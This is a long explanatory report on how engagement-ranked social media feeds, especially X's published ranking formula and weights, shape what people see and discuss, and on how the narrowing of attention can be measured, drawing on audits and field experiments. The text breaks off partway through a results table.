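# How ranked social media feeds affect what people discuss and how widely public attention is spread

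## What is a ranked feed, and how can a narrowing of attention be measured?

A ranked feed is a stream of posts that a social media platform orders by a computed score instead of by time. The score usually predicts engagement, meaning recorded reactions such as likes, replies, reposts, clicks and viewing time. TikTok's For You page, Facebook's feed and the For You tab on X all work this way. The older design, the chronological feed, lists posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first.

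One worry about ranked feeds is that they change what people discuss, by drawing them away from difficult writing, from sustained discussion of one public issue, and from what particular courts or school boards are doing. Another is that they narrow the range of things people pay attention to, either individually or across a whole public. Pal, Goyal and colleagues (2026) raise the first worry in *Algorithmic Cultivation*. They compared people who had engaged with one of three feeds on Bluesky, a decentralised platform that opened to the public in 2024, with similar people who had not. The topics that shrank included book censorship, the ethics of energy, and a cluster of literary words such as "craven" and "praxis". They took this to suggest that feeds pull users "away from rhetorically dense or issue-bounded discourse". Is that right, does it hold for ranked feeds in general, and do the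 same feeds also narrow attention?

Both questions are hard, mostly because a ranked feed learns from its users while its users respond to the feed. A feed may fill up with quarrels because the ranking favours them or because users like them. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that such effects come from the interaction between ranking and users, not from one or the other. It adds that researchers are not close to observing the whole loop, partly because platforms give them too little access. Narrowing is also hard to measure because the word can mean several things, and a feed can produce one kind of narrowing while undoing another.

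### How a feed is put together

The Knight First Amendment Institute also published a comparison of five large platforms' feeds, which describes the same three-stage design in all of them. The system gathers candidate posts, scores them, and assembles the feed from the scores. There can be anywhere from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of candidates. Some come from accounts the user follows, some from accounts or posts that the user's friends have reacted to, and some from strangers with no connection to the user.

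X has published an unusually detailed account of how its feed works. According to X (2026), the system collects recent posts from accounts the user follows and searches the rest of the site for posts similar to those the user has engaged with before. It removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked or muted accounts. A neural network then uses the user's past reactions to estimate the probability of fifteen actions for each remaining post, ranging from liking and replying to muting the author or reporting the post. The system combines these estimates into one score using a weighted sum. It lowers the scores of posts by authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly, sorts the posts by score, and keeps the top ones.

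X says it has removed every hand-built feature from this process. On that account, no engineer decides that a post about a school board is worth less than a post about a cat. If the school board post ranks lower, that is because of what the network has learned from people's reactions and how X weights those reactions. In August 2026, as Pensler reported in *Auf GitHub*, X published its core ranking and filtering code, together with a tool that lets users see how ranking affected their own posts. The release helps outside researchers a good deal, but they still can't tell from it what any particular person saw, since the predictions depend on that person's history.

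Platforms rank posts by engagement, such as taps, because they can record it immediately. A platform may want happy users who come back next month, but it can't measure their future happiness when choosing the next post. The Knight First Amendment Institute knows of no platform that asks users after each post whether they liked it, so platforms use reactions as a proxy for liking, and sometimes viewing time as a proxy for both.

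A chronological feed doesn't use this prediction, and it usually draws on a smaller pool of posts. According to the Institute, only half of the candidates for X's For You feed come from sources the user has chosen, whereas a chronological feed shows posts from strangers mainly when a followed account reposts them. Moving someone from one feed to the other therefore changes both whose posts they see and the order, so a researcher who sees an effect can't immediately tell which change caused it. Posts can also go viral in a chronological feed, because reposting alone can spread them very widely. Twitter (now X) relied almost entirely on following and reposting until it introduced ranking in 2016.

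The phrase "algorithmic feed" also covers feeds on Bluesky that outside developers and ordinary users build and others can opt into. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) reports interviews with some of these builders and lists a literary fandom feed that gathers posts by keyword, a community feed that combines keywords with lists of users, and one feed with its own personalised algorithm. A keyword filter is an algorithm, but it doesn't predict what anyone will like. The News feed that Pal and colleagues studied collects headlines from verified news organisations, which differs from what TikTok does, so their findings bear only indirectly on engagement ranking.

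### Being shown, reading, caring, posting

Suppose a feed shows a user ten posts about a court case. The user reads two of them, tells a pollster that housing is the country's biggest problem, and then posts a picture of a dog. All four facts are about attention in some sense. A study could measure any one of them and, depending on which it chose, report that the feed had or hadn't directed the user's attention to the case.

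Exposure means the posts a feed shows someone. People read only some of those posts, and the feed shows only some of the posts that could have appeared. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, a figure the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay cites to explain why order matters so much. Researchers generally have to ask people what they think is important, because that is a matter of judgement. Much research relies on what people post because it is public and easy to collect in bulk, but people don't post about most of what they read.

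Researchers often have to use one of these as a stand-in for another. Pal and colleagues date exposure to a feed from a user's first visible reaction, such as a like, a repost or a bookmark, because their Bluesky data do not record when anyone first viewed it. This is sensible, but it means that their "exposed" users are all people who reacted, and someone who read the feed for a year without reacting may count as unexposed. Research on recommendations has a similar gap between what a system offers and what people consume. In *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) measure consumption and stress that this can give different results from measuring what a system recommends.

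### Dense, issue-bounded and institution-specific talk

Dense discourse contains a lot of argument, specialised vocabulary or complex sentences. An invented example is the post "The novel's praxis of refusal presupposes the very sincerity that its craven narrator sets out to ironise." It is hard to read, although it mentions no public issue or institution.

Issue-bounded discourse stays within one defined public issue, such as energy policy or book bans. It can be simple, as in "My electricity bill went up again. Build the wind farm already."

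Institution-specific discourse is discussion of a named institution and what it does. An example is "The Millbrook school board has moved Tuesday's meeting to 2pm, when every parent is at work." The institution could also be a court or a literary prize committee.

A long legal argument about the Millbrook board's removal of a novel from its libraries can have all of these properties at once. But a post can also have some without the others, so each property needs its own measure. Density can be measured through words and sentences. Pal and colleagues, for instance, measure complexity as the average number of letters per word, which would rate a post full of words like "unfortunately" above a closely reasoned argument in short words. To measure subject matter, they use software to sort posts by similarity of meaning, which gave 293 topics. A fall in one topic about energy doesn't show that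 people write less about public issues, because they may have moved to a different issue. Ornate vocabulary can also decline while words get longer and sentences become more formal overall.

### Counting topics

Saying that attention has narrowed requires a number for how wide it was. The usual starting point is Shannon entropy, a quantity from information theory. Take a list of topics and let *p* be the share of someone's attention that goes to each one, so that the shares add up to 1. Then

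H = −Σ p ln p

where ln is the natural logarithm and the sum runs over all the topics. When one topic takes everything, H is 0. When *n* topics take equal shares, H reaches its maximum, ln *n*. In between, H rises as attention spreads out.

An entropy of 0.94 is hard for most people to interpret, so it helps to convert it to an effective number, exp(H), where H is the entropy. This is the number of equally popular topics that would have the same entropy. If four topics each get a quarter of the attention, the effective number is 4. If one of them gets nearly all of it, the effective number falls towards 1, even though all four topics are still there.

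*Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (van Dam, 2019) uses the example of a forest divided into plots to show that diversity can also be split into two factors. The species diversity of the whole forest equals the average diversity within a plot multiplied by the diversity between plots. The diversity between plots is 1 if all the plots have the same mix of species, and it equals the number of plots if they are of equal size and share no species. If we treat users as the plots and topics as the species, within-user diversity is how varied a person's attention is on average, between-user diversity is how much people differ from one another, and the product is the diversity of the public's attention.

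As an example, two users each divide the same amount of attention among four topics: energy, schools, football and film. In the first case, each user is in a bubble. User A gives 90% to energy and 10% to schools, while user B gives 10% to football and 90% to film. A's entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325, so A's effective number of topics is exp(0.325), or about 1.4. B's is the same. Their pooled shares are 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, which give an entropy of about 1.02 and an effective number of about 2.8. In the second case, both users give 70% to energy and 10% to each of the other topics.

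| | User A's shares | User B's shares | Effective number for each user | Between-user factor | Effective number for the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble | 0.9, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.9 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Concentration | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 2.6 | 1 | 2.6 |

From the first row to the second, each person's range nearly doubles, while the public's range shrinks a little. A researcher who looked only at individuals would correctly report that the feed had broadened each person's attention, while one who looked only at the total would correctly report that it had narrowed public attention. The two ranges can also move in the same direction. If energy went on to take 97% of everyone's attention and the other topics got 1% each, both ranges would drop to about 1.2.

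In a field experiment at Spotify, *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) found something like a move towards the first row. More personalised podcast recommendations lowered the entropy of what existing podcast listeners streamed and made listeners less like one another. Average entropy across all users can mislead here, because personalisation also brought in many people who would not otherwise have streamed podcasts. This could raise the average even if existing listeners were streaming a narrower range.

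Research on recommendation also describes the opposite pattern, called the diversity paradox, in which individuals' attention broadens while the public's narrows. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a simulation study, found that the result for individuals depends on when it is measured. Users who follow recommendations more often can end up with more varied consumption than users who follow them less, but everyone's consumption narrows over time.

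These patterns correspond to two familiar complaints. Eli Pariser's "filter bubble" is the narrow range of content that personalisation picks for one user based on that user's past behaviour. Homogenisation is users becoming more alike. Anwar and colleagues combine both kinds of diversity in one measure of the filter bubble effect. They place every item on a scale of genres, then divide between-user diversity (the variance of users' average positions) by within-user diversity (the average variance of each user's own choices). By this definition, a filter bubble can weaken just because everyone moves towards the same popular items, even if no user's own choices become more varied. A finding that recommendations "reduce filter bubbles" may therefore mean only that users became more alike.

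The effective number also has weaknesses. It doesn't account for how different the topics are, so equal attention to four football clubs scores the same as equal attention to football, courts, energy and film. It also depends on how finely the researcher has divided the topics. And exp(H) is only one of the Hill numbers, a family of measures that differ in how much weight they give rare topics, as *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) explains. The simplest just counts the topics present, which gives four for the public in both rows of the example and so shows no narrowing. Another, 1/Σp², gives rare topics less weight than exp(H) does. For the public, it falls from 2.4 to 1.9, a much bigger drop than the one in the table. None of these measures is wrong, but a claim that attention has narrowed by some percentage means little unless the reader knows which one the researcher used and how the topics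 were defined.

### Limited room

The usual reason for looking at shares of attention is that people can always post more, but attention is limited. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes the economist Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". In 1988 the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk built a model of social problems on the same idea. In their model, problems compete for public attention in arenas such as the news media. Each arena has a finite "carrying capacity", and a problem has to supply sustained drama to keep its place. A problem's success in one arena can help it grow in others, but it also leaves less room for other problems. According to a piece on Big Think, an issue that rises on the news agenda is likely to push others down.

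Agenda-setting is a related effect, in which the prominence of an issue in the media influences how important people think it is. In a classic 1972 study of the 1968 US presidential campaign, the communication scholars Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw compared the issues that undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, considered most important with those the news media had emphasised, and found a close match. Unlike users of a personalised feed, those voters had access to largely the same newspapers and broadcasts. If prominence in a feed works on people as prominence in the news did, then a feed that creates bubbles would give a public many separate agendas, and a feed that concentrates attention would give it one short agenda. This is a large assumption, because it requires that what a feed shows people changes what they care about.

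Carrying capacity is also less fixed than shares make it appear. Shares always add up to 1, so one topic's share can rise only if another's falls. Suppose posts about energy rise from 100 to 150 while all posts rise from 1,000 to 2,000. Energy's share falls from 10% to 7.5%, even though people are writing 50% more posts about it. Whether that counts as a loss depends on whether one cares about the number of posts about energy or their share of the total.

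### Four kinds of study

An audit records what a feed shows. Researchers may run automated accounts with scripted habits, or collect the feeds of volunteers, and then compare the ranked posts with what a chronological feed would have shown the same account at the same moment. This is the most direct evidence on exposure. Automated accounts allow a clean comparison but a somewhat less realistic one, because people lose interest and change their minds and scripts don't. An audit alone also can't show that anybody read the posts or wrote differently afterwards.

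In a randomised experiment, researchers assign each person a feed at random. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average in every respect, even those nobody thought to measure, so a later difference between them is good evidence that the feed caused it. The main limit is scale. An experiment that moves a few thousand people to a chronological feed leaves everybody else on the ranked one, still writing posts to suit it. It can show what the switch does to those few thousand over some weeks, but not what public discussion would be like if the whole platform switched and writers had years to adapt.

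When researchers can't assign feeds, they can use a matched comparison, in which they compare people who used a feed with people who didn't but who looked similar beforehand. Pal and colleagues used 520 measures of each user's earlier activity, vocabulary and style to estimate how likely each person was to engage with the feed, then compared users and non-users with similar estimates. The method handles very large numbers of people in their ordinary surroundings, but it can't rule out differences that left no trace in the earlier posts. For example, someone who has just enrolled on a biology degree may start liking posts in a science feed and writing about biology in the same week, and researchers will wrongly attribute the change in writing to the feed.

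Simulations replace people with simple rules. In the model that Anwar and colleagues built, each user has a favourite genre and picks one new item per round, based on noisy impressions of its quality and genre and on whatever the recommender adds. The payoff from an item is its quality minus its distance from the user's taste. A researcher can run the simulation for as long as needed, swap the recommender, and observe individuals and the whole population together, which no outside experimenter can do on a real platform. But the results depend on the rules. The users in this model never write anything. Their tastes also never change, so the model can show a recommender steering their choices but not altering what they like.

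## What kinds of posts does ranking by predicted engagement favour?

Ranking by predicted engagement favours posts that a platform's model predicts people will react to, especially in the ways the platform counts most. On Twitter it has shown people more anger than a chronological feed does, and in an experiment on Bluesky it showed them more politics. There is much less evidence on whether it also favours less dense writing.

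### The scoring formula

The weighted sum that turns a model's predictions into a single score for each post looks like this:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

The sum runs over all the actions the model predicts, such as liking or replying, and the platform chooses the weights.

Take two invented posts. One is a thread that goes through a school board's budget line by line, and the other is an attack on the people who want to cut that budget. For a particular user, the model gives the budget thread a 0.04 probability of a like and a 0.005 probability of a reply. It gives the attack 0.03 for each. If the platform counts only likes, the budget thread wins by 0.04 to 0.03. But suppose the platform gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10:

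- Budget thread: (1 × 0.04) + (10 × 0.005) = 0.09
- Attack: (1 × 0.03) + (10 × 0.03) = 0.33

The attack now scores nearly four times as much, although the posts and the user haven't changed. It ranks first at any reply weight above 0.4.

The attack ranks higher because people are more likely to reply to it, and the formula, which has no term for hostility, counts an angry reply the same as any other. A platform can sometimes fix this by changing a weight. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each five times the weight of an ordinary like. It later cut the weight of the angry reaction in stages, eventually to zero, after evidence that the high weight led to more misinformation and toxic content.

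### What X has published

In 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its engagement weights, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. A like had a weight of 0.5 and a repost 1. The reply weight seems to have changed soon after publication. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, equates one reply with 27 reposts, while *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an online guide to the 2023 weights, gives a reply a weight of 13.5, or 27 times that of a like. The largest weight, 75, went to a reply that the post's author then engaged with.

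X released code for a new ranking system in January and May 2026 but added the weights only in August. The table lists the main weights from *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a marketing firm's guide to the code. The trade site Social Media Today reports the same main figures.

| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 | Compared with a like |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 | 40 |
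| Replying, quoting, or sharing by direct message | 5 | 10 |
| Following the author | 4 | 8 |
| Reposting | 1 | 2 |
| Liking | 0.5 | 1 |
| Opening a link in the post | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 | −86.4 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 | −117.6 |
| Reporting the post | −234 | −468 |

X now counts a reply as worth ten likes, down from 27 in 2023. The August list no longer includes a special weight for replies that the author engages with, and link-copying now has the largest positive weight. Viewing time counts too. Narayanan noted that the 2023 formula didn't appear to use pauses while scrolling, and he approved because people pause over trashy posts that they would never repost. The new system also predicts about sixty things for each post, compared with the fifteen actions in X's own description, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*,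 a walk-through of the code whose writer read it with the help of AI.

The weights apply to the predicted probabilities that one viewer will take each action, not to counts of what other people have done. The −468 weight therefore doesn't mean that one report cancels 468 likes, which is a popular misreading. The weights also partly reflect how rare each action is. People rarely report posts, so the predicted probability of a report is usually tiny and would barely affect the score without a large weight.

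*A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes two adjustments the system makes after adding up a post's score. The system cuts the scores of posts from strangers by 25% and penalises posts that are too similar to others in the same batch. The similarity penalty should make it harder for one topic to fill a feed, however much the user likes it.

X also raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts by friends (users who follow each other). Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, explained why in a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He said that the reply prediction had been the largest contributor to people seeing "ragebait", meaning posts that provoke anger to get a response, and that boosting it for friends' posts had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He described the boost as fifteenfold, but the code adds 15 to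 a weight of 5, which makes it fourfold. The article gives no data for the drop in ragebait. Still, Bier ran the product, and he blamed the same part of the formula that decides the school board example.

Published weights aren't enough to work out what people end up seeing. Narayanan points out that in 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but that this didn't necessarily multiply their audience by the same amount, because audience size also depends on how users and the ranking respond to each other. Outsiders also can't check that X runs the code it has published, as commenters pointed out under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Measuring the effect on real feeds therefore requires collecting those feeds.

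### Audits of Twitter and X

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one for 806 users in February 2023. Using a browser extension, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranked feed would have shown each user and, at the same moment, the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked the user, for each tweet, whether it was political, whether its author was angry or hostile to the other political side, and whether the user wanted to see tweets like it.

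In the ranked feed, 62% of political tweets expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Across all tweets, political or not, ranking raised expressed anger by 0.47 standard deviations, about twice its effect on sadness or anxiety.

Readers reported more of every emotion the survey asked about, including happiness, with the ranked tweets. The researchers had expected them to feel happier and less angry, reasoning that a platform wants people to come back.

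The question about wanting to see similar tweets was there to test whether people like angry tweets, in which case the ranking would be giving them what they want. Users wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall (0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted the ranked *political* tweets less (0.18 standard deviations). At least in politics, then, the ranking favoured tweets that people reacted to but would rather not have seen.

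The ranked feed also showed people more tweets from their political opponents, often the angriest ones. The other side's share of political tweets was 11% in the chronological feed and 16% in the ranked one, while the share from the user's own side was 48% and 50%.

The audit covers only the top ten tweets and predates X's current ranking system. Its participants were younger and more Democratic than American adults in general.

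The second audit examined the values that posts express. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024 and collected both their For You feeds and the posts available from accounts they followed. A language model labelled each post for 19 basic human values from a list by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition, caring and societal security. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the For You feed, and compared the results with users' own stated values.

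They made this comparison with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. People tended to follow accounts that shared their values, with a correlation of 0.30 between users' values and those in the posts available from these accounts. But the correlation between users' values and the values that the ranking amplified was −0.15. It was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans, which is close to no relationship. In a replication, the figures were −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans. The finding that X's ranking amplifies values its users don't share is therefore fairly solid for Democrats but doubtful for Republicans.

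Epstein and colleagues think replies explain much of this. The posts that users liked or reposted tended to match their values (correlations between 0.22 and 0.41), but the posts they replied to did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). If Democrats reply to posts they object to, and X gives replies a large weight, the ranking will show them more such posts, which then draw more replies.

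This explanation is plausible and agrees with what Bier said, but there is little evidence for the part about replies. The team recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people within a day of collecting the feeds. Only 6.8% of these were replies, which would be about 65. The researchers say the mechanism still needs a causal test. Stanford HAI's news article about the study, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), makes the broader claim that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The study's figures show the opposite for likes and reposts, which made up most of the engagement.

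Other work finds a gap between what people react to and what they would choose. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants set up feeds according to values they wanted to see, and the order of posts in these feeds did not correlate with the order in their engagement-ranked feeds. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) distinguished clearly between news that draws engagement and news that an ideal feed should put first. They also cared about the balance of the feed as a whole. A formula that scores posts one at a time can't account for that balance unless a later step adjusts for it.

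### Changing what the ranking rewards

Milli and colleagues used the tweets they had already collected to test whether a different ranking objective would produce calmer feeds. For each user, they built a hypothetical feed from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the user most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked one, but it became less partisan almost entirely by dropping tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side didn't. There may have been too few civil tweets from opponents among the twenty to use as replacements.

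Brady (2026) and a team mostly from Northwestern University tested an alternative to engagement ranking on live feeds in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. Reviewers at *Nature* assessed the plan before the study began, which makes it harder for researchers to pick out flattering results afterwards. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), the university's account of the work, describes three feeds on Bluesky. One ranked posts by engagement, using strategies like those of X, Facebook and TikTok, and another was chronological. The third gave less prominence to accounts that engagement ranking usually over-amplifies, regardless of what they posted about. The researchers randomly assigned 2,000 users to these feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 US election.

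After the election, people with the engagement-ranked feed saw 57.3% more political posts than people with the chronological one. They also saw more posts that appealed to group loyalty, morality or emotion. The redesigned feed showed fewer of both kinds of post than the engagement-ranked feed, and less toxic content, and its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. Much of engagement ranking's effect on a feed's content therefore seems to come from amplifying a small number of accounts that are very good at provoking reactions and are also more political and more toxic than others.

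Hardly anyone in the experiment engaged with the divisive posts, whichever feed they had. This complicates Epstein and colleagues' explanation that the ranking selects posts for users based on their own angry replies. On Bluesky, the reactions that pushed divisive posts up must have come largely from other people. Both explanations could be right, since X's ranking is highly personalised and the researchers' feed may have depended more on the whole community's reactions. But the remedies would differ, because a user who stops replying to infuriating posts could still see them if the ranking depends on strangers' replies.

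*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, tested the effect of moving only hostile political posts in people's X feeds. It appeared as a preprint in 2024 and then in *Science* in 2025. Earlier experiments had mostly replaced the whole ranking with a chronological feed or changed how much people saw from the other party, and both of those alter many things at once. Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes as feeds loaded. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, they moved those posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users. Feelings towards the other party became about two points warmer on a 100-point scale when the posts moved down, and about two points colder when they moved up. The experiment shows that the position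 of one kind of post in a feed can affect readers within days. It doesn't show that X's own ranking favours hostile posts, because the researchers decided where those posts appeared.

Many platforms now use predictions of how users would answer survey questions about a post, as well as engagement, to rank it. Milli and colleagues attribute this to a workshop of 18 experts from seven major platforms, who also agreed that using these predictions can bring users back more often. But surveys supply far less data than likes and replies do, and engagement still dominates the ranking.

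### Do dense posts lose out?

None of these audits and experiments measured whether a feed favours or disfavours dense writing, discussion that stays on one public issue, or posts about particular institutions. Milli and colleagues asked about emotion, partisanship and hostility, Epstein and colleagues scored values, and Brady's team looked at political, toxic, moral and emotional content. A thread about a budget and a one-line joke about it could get the same ratings on all these measures.

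A few results come close to showing which subjects engagement ranking favours. Brady's team found that it increased political posts, so in that experiment it pushed people towards public affairs in a broad sense. But political posts could increase overall even if posts about energy policy became rarer and attacks on the other party more common. Epstein and colleagues found that X demoted posts expressing concern for nature and amplified posts expressing concern for societal security. That might favour crime over conservation as a subject, but the study measured values rather than issues, and the effect for nature was tiny. *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that bears on the mix of news, activist and entertainment posts, but these categories don't identify a post's subject, since news outlets cover many subjects.

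*Platform architecture is associated with the form and breadth of public engagement*, a study of the Chinese platforms Douyin and Xiaohongshu, found that people who relied more on algorithmic feeds engaged more with educational issues. This is the opposite of what people worried about issue-bounded talk would expect. But it is only an association, and people who care about schools may already be more likely to use these feeds.

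The claim that ranking pushes dense posts down is therefore an inference from the finding that it pushes hostile posts up. The inference has some support, because if ten angry tweets take the top ten places in a feed, other posts have to move down.

The angry tweets could be displacing holiday photographs rather than dense posts. A post can also be both hostile and dense. Lawyers produce some of the most hostile writing about court rulings, at great length and with footnotes, and a ranking that rewards anger could easily reward that too. Whether ranking favours dense posts depends on how they compare with competing posts on every action in the formula, and the school board example shows how easily the result can change.

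If the weight of a like stays at 1, the attack leads by 0.33 to 0.09, a gap of 0.24. On the same scale, X's August weights give 0.008 for each second of viewing. The budget thread would therefore match the attack's score if the model expected the user to spend 30 seconds longer on it than on the attack. That is about 120 words at an ordinary reading speed, which isn't much for a thread about a budget. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns against treating such sums as real exchange rates, since the result depends on how the model scales its predictions. But they do show that long reading times can affect a post's ranking.

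Other actions could also close the gap. Explanatory posts are the kind people send to friends, and a 0.006 higher probability of copying the thread's link would be enough. If the thread named a school that was about to close, parents might reply to it as often as others reply to the attack, and the thread would then score 0.34 to the attack's 0.33. The attack might also annoy people, and if its probability of being reported were just 0.001 higher, its score would fall below the thread's.

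The penalties can hurt the budget thread too. Someone bored by it may tap "not interested", and an increase of about 0.003 in the predicted probability of that tap would subtract more than the thread's whole original score. Posts about courts and school boards are also at a disadvantage because they often link to a ruling or a news report. PPC Land's *How X's algorithm silently kills your links without explicitly penalizing them* (2026) found that X's January code didn't predict clicks on outside links at all. The August weights do include opening a link, but at less than half the value of a like, so a post may gain almost nothing when a reader leaves to study a ruling for twenty minutes.

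X ranks posts separately for each person, so the order depends on who is looking. Suppose one user in ten would read the budget thread for a minute, while the others would scroll past in two seconds. The average viewing time is about eight seconds, which adds only 0.06 to the score. For the one in ten, the full minute adds 0.48 and puts the thread well ahead of the attack, which stays on top for everyone else. The same formula could draw some people towards dense writing and the rest away from it, and an average over all users would hide this. Posters' responses to these rewards could shift the balance again.

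A direct test would be easy to design. Researchers could collect each person's ranked and chronological posts at the same moment, as Milli and colleagues did. They could then rate every post for the complexity of its writing, whether it stays on one public issue and whether it discusses a named institution. They would need to separate posts by strangers from posts by followed accounts, because a ranked feed includes both. They could also move dense posts up or down in people's feeds, using the method of Piccardi and colleagues, to see whether people read them.

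## What happens when a ranked feed is switched on or off?

In a 2023 field experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, switching the ranked feed on changed which political issues people considered most important and which accounts they followed, but switching it off for people who already had it changed neither. These results help explain why an earlier and much better-known experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched ranking off, found no effect on people's politics. They also bear on whether it helps to offer people a feed without personalised ranking, a question that legislators in Europe and Australia have taken up.

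### How the X experiment worked

In July 2023 the polling firm YouGov recruited American adults for an experiment. All of them said they used X at least several times a month. X let users choose between a ranked feed (the For You tab) and a chronological one (the Following tab), so the researchers didn't need the company's help. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two tabs and paid them to stay on it. About seven weeks later, 4,965 people completed a second survey, and about 85% of them said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

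Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the ranked feed, X's default, and 24% used the chronological feed. Random assignment therefore produced four groups: those who stayed on the chronological feed, those who moved from it to the ranked feed, those who stayed on the ranked feed, and those who moved from it to the chronological feed. Comparing the first two groups (1,206 people) shows the effect of switching ranking on, and comparing the last two (3,759 people) shows the effect of switching it off.

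To find out what the feeds contained, the researchers offered participants extra money to run a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed, whichever one the participant was using. At the start, 784 people ran it, and 599 did at the end, which gave more than 268,000 posts. A language model sorted the posts by political leaning and type of account, and human annotators checked samples of its work.

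### What the two feeds contained

| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Adjusted difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| News organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% | −15.5 |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | +5.9 |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | +9.1 |
| Official accounts | 4.8% | 5.1% | +0.4 |
| Other accounts | 4.5% | 4.7% | +0.1 |
| Political posts, from any account | 46.5% | 50.2% | +3.9 |

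The last column compares the two feeds of the same person, so it differs slightly from the gap between the raw shares.

News organisations had less than half as much space in the ranked feed as in the chronological feed. Entertainment accounts took most of the space they lost, and activists took most of the rest. Political posts were still slightly more common in the ranked feed, so much less of the political content can have come from news organisations. Posts in the ranked feed were also far more popular, with a median of 933 likes against 40 in the chronological feed.

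For two reasons, the table doesn't quite establish Gauthier and colleagues' claim that X's algorithm demotes news.

The first is that the ranked feed adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. If these made up half the feed and none came from news organisations, the news share would fall from 26.7% to about 13%, which is most of the drop to 11.3%, even if the ranking treated every followed account equally. Nobody has reported what share of posts in this sample came from unfollowed accounts, so it's unclear how much of the fall came from adding those posts and how much from ranking down news outlets that people followed.

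The other reason is that a chronological feed has its own bias, because it gives each account space in proportion to how often it posts. A newspaper that posts sixty times a day takes up sixty times as much of the feed as a friend who posts once. So 26.7% partly reflects how often newsrooms post, and isn't a reliable measure of how much news people want or how much a neutral feed would show them.

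A smaller audit from the same year, *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), found a change in the same direction. Stephanie Wang and colleagues used a browser tool to restrict 243 people to one of X's two feeds for a week and then to the other, in random order. The ranked feed contained less news, but that news was slightly more reliable, less extreme, and less likely to match the reader's own politics. The number of news posts is therefore a poor guide to how well a feed informs people, and some of the posts that disappear may come from partisan outlets that people chose to follow.

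Gauthier and colleagues found that the ranked feed also increased the share of conservative posts more than the share of liberal posts, by 2.9 percentage points compared with 1.0. Liberal posts were still about twice as common as conservative ones in both feeds, in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argued in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the ranking promoted whatever drew engagement, which was more conservative in that country and year. If so, the same formula could favour the left elsewhere. The experiment can't show whether this is true because it covered only one platform during one summer.

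### What changed when people switched

The next table gives the raw averages for the four groups at the end of the seven weeks.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Score for Republican-favoured priorities (0 to 100) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
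| Don't view Volodymyr Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

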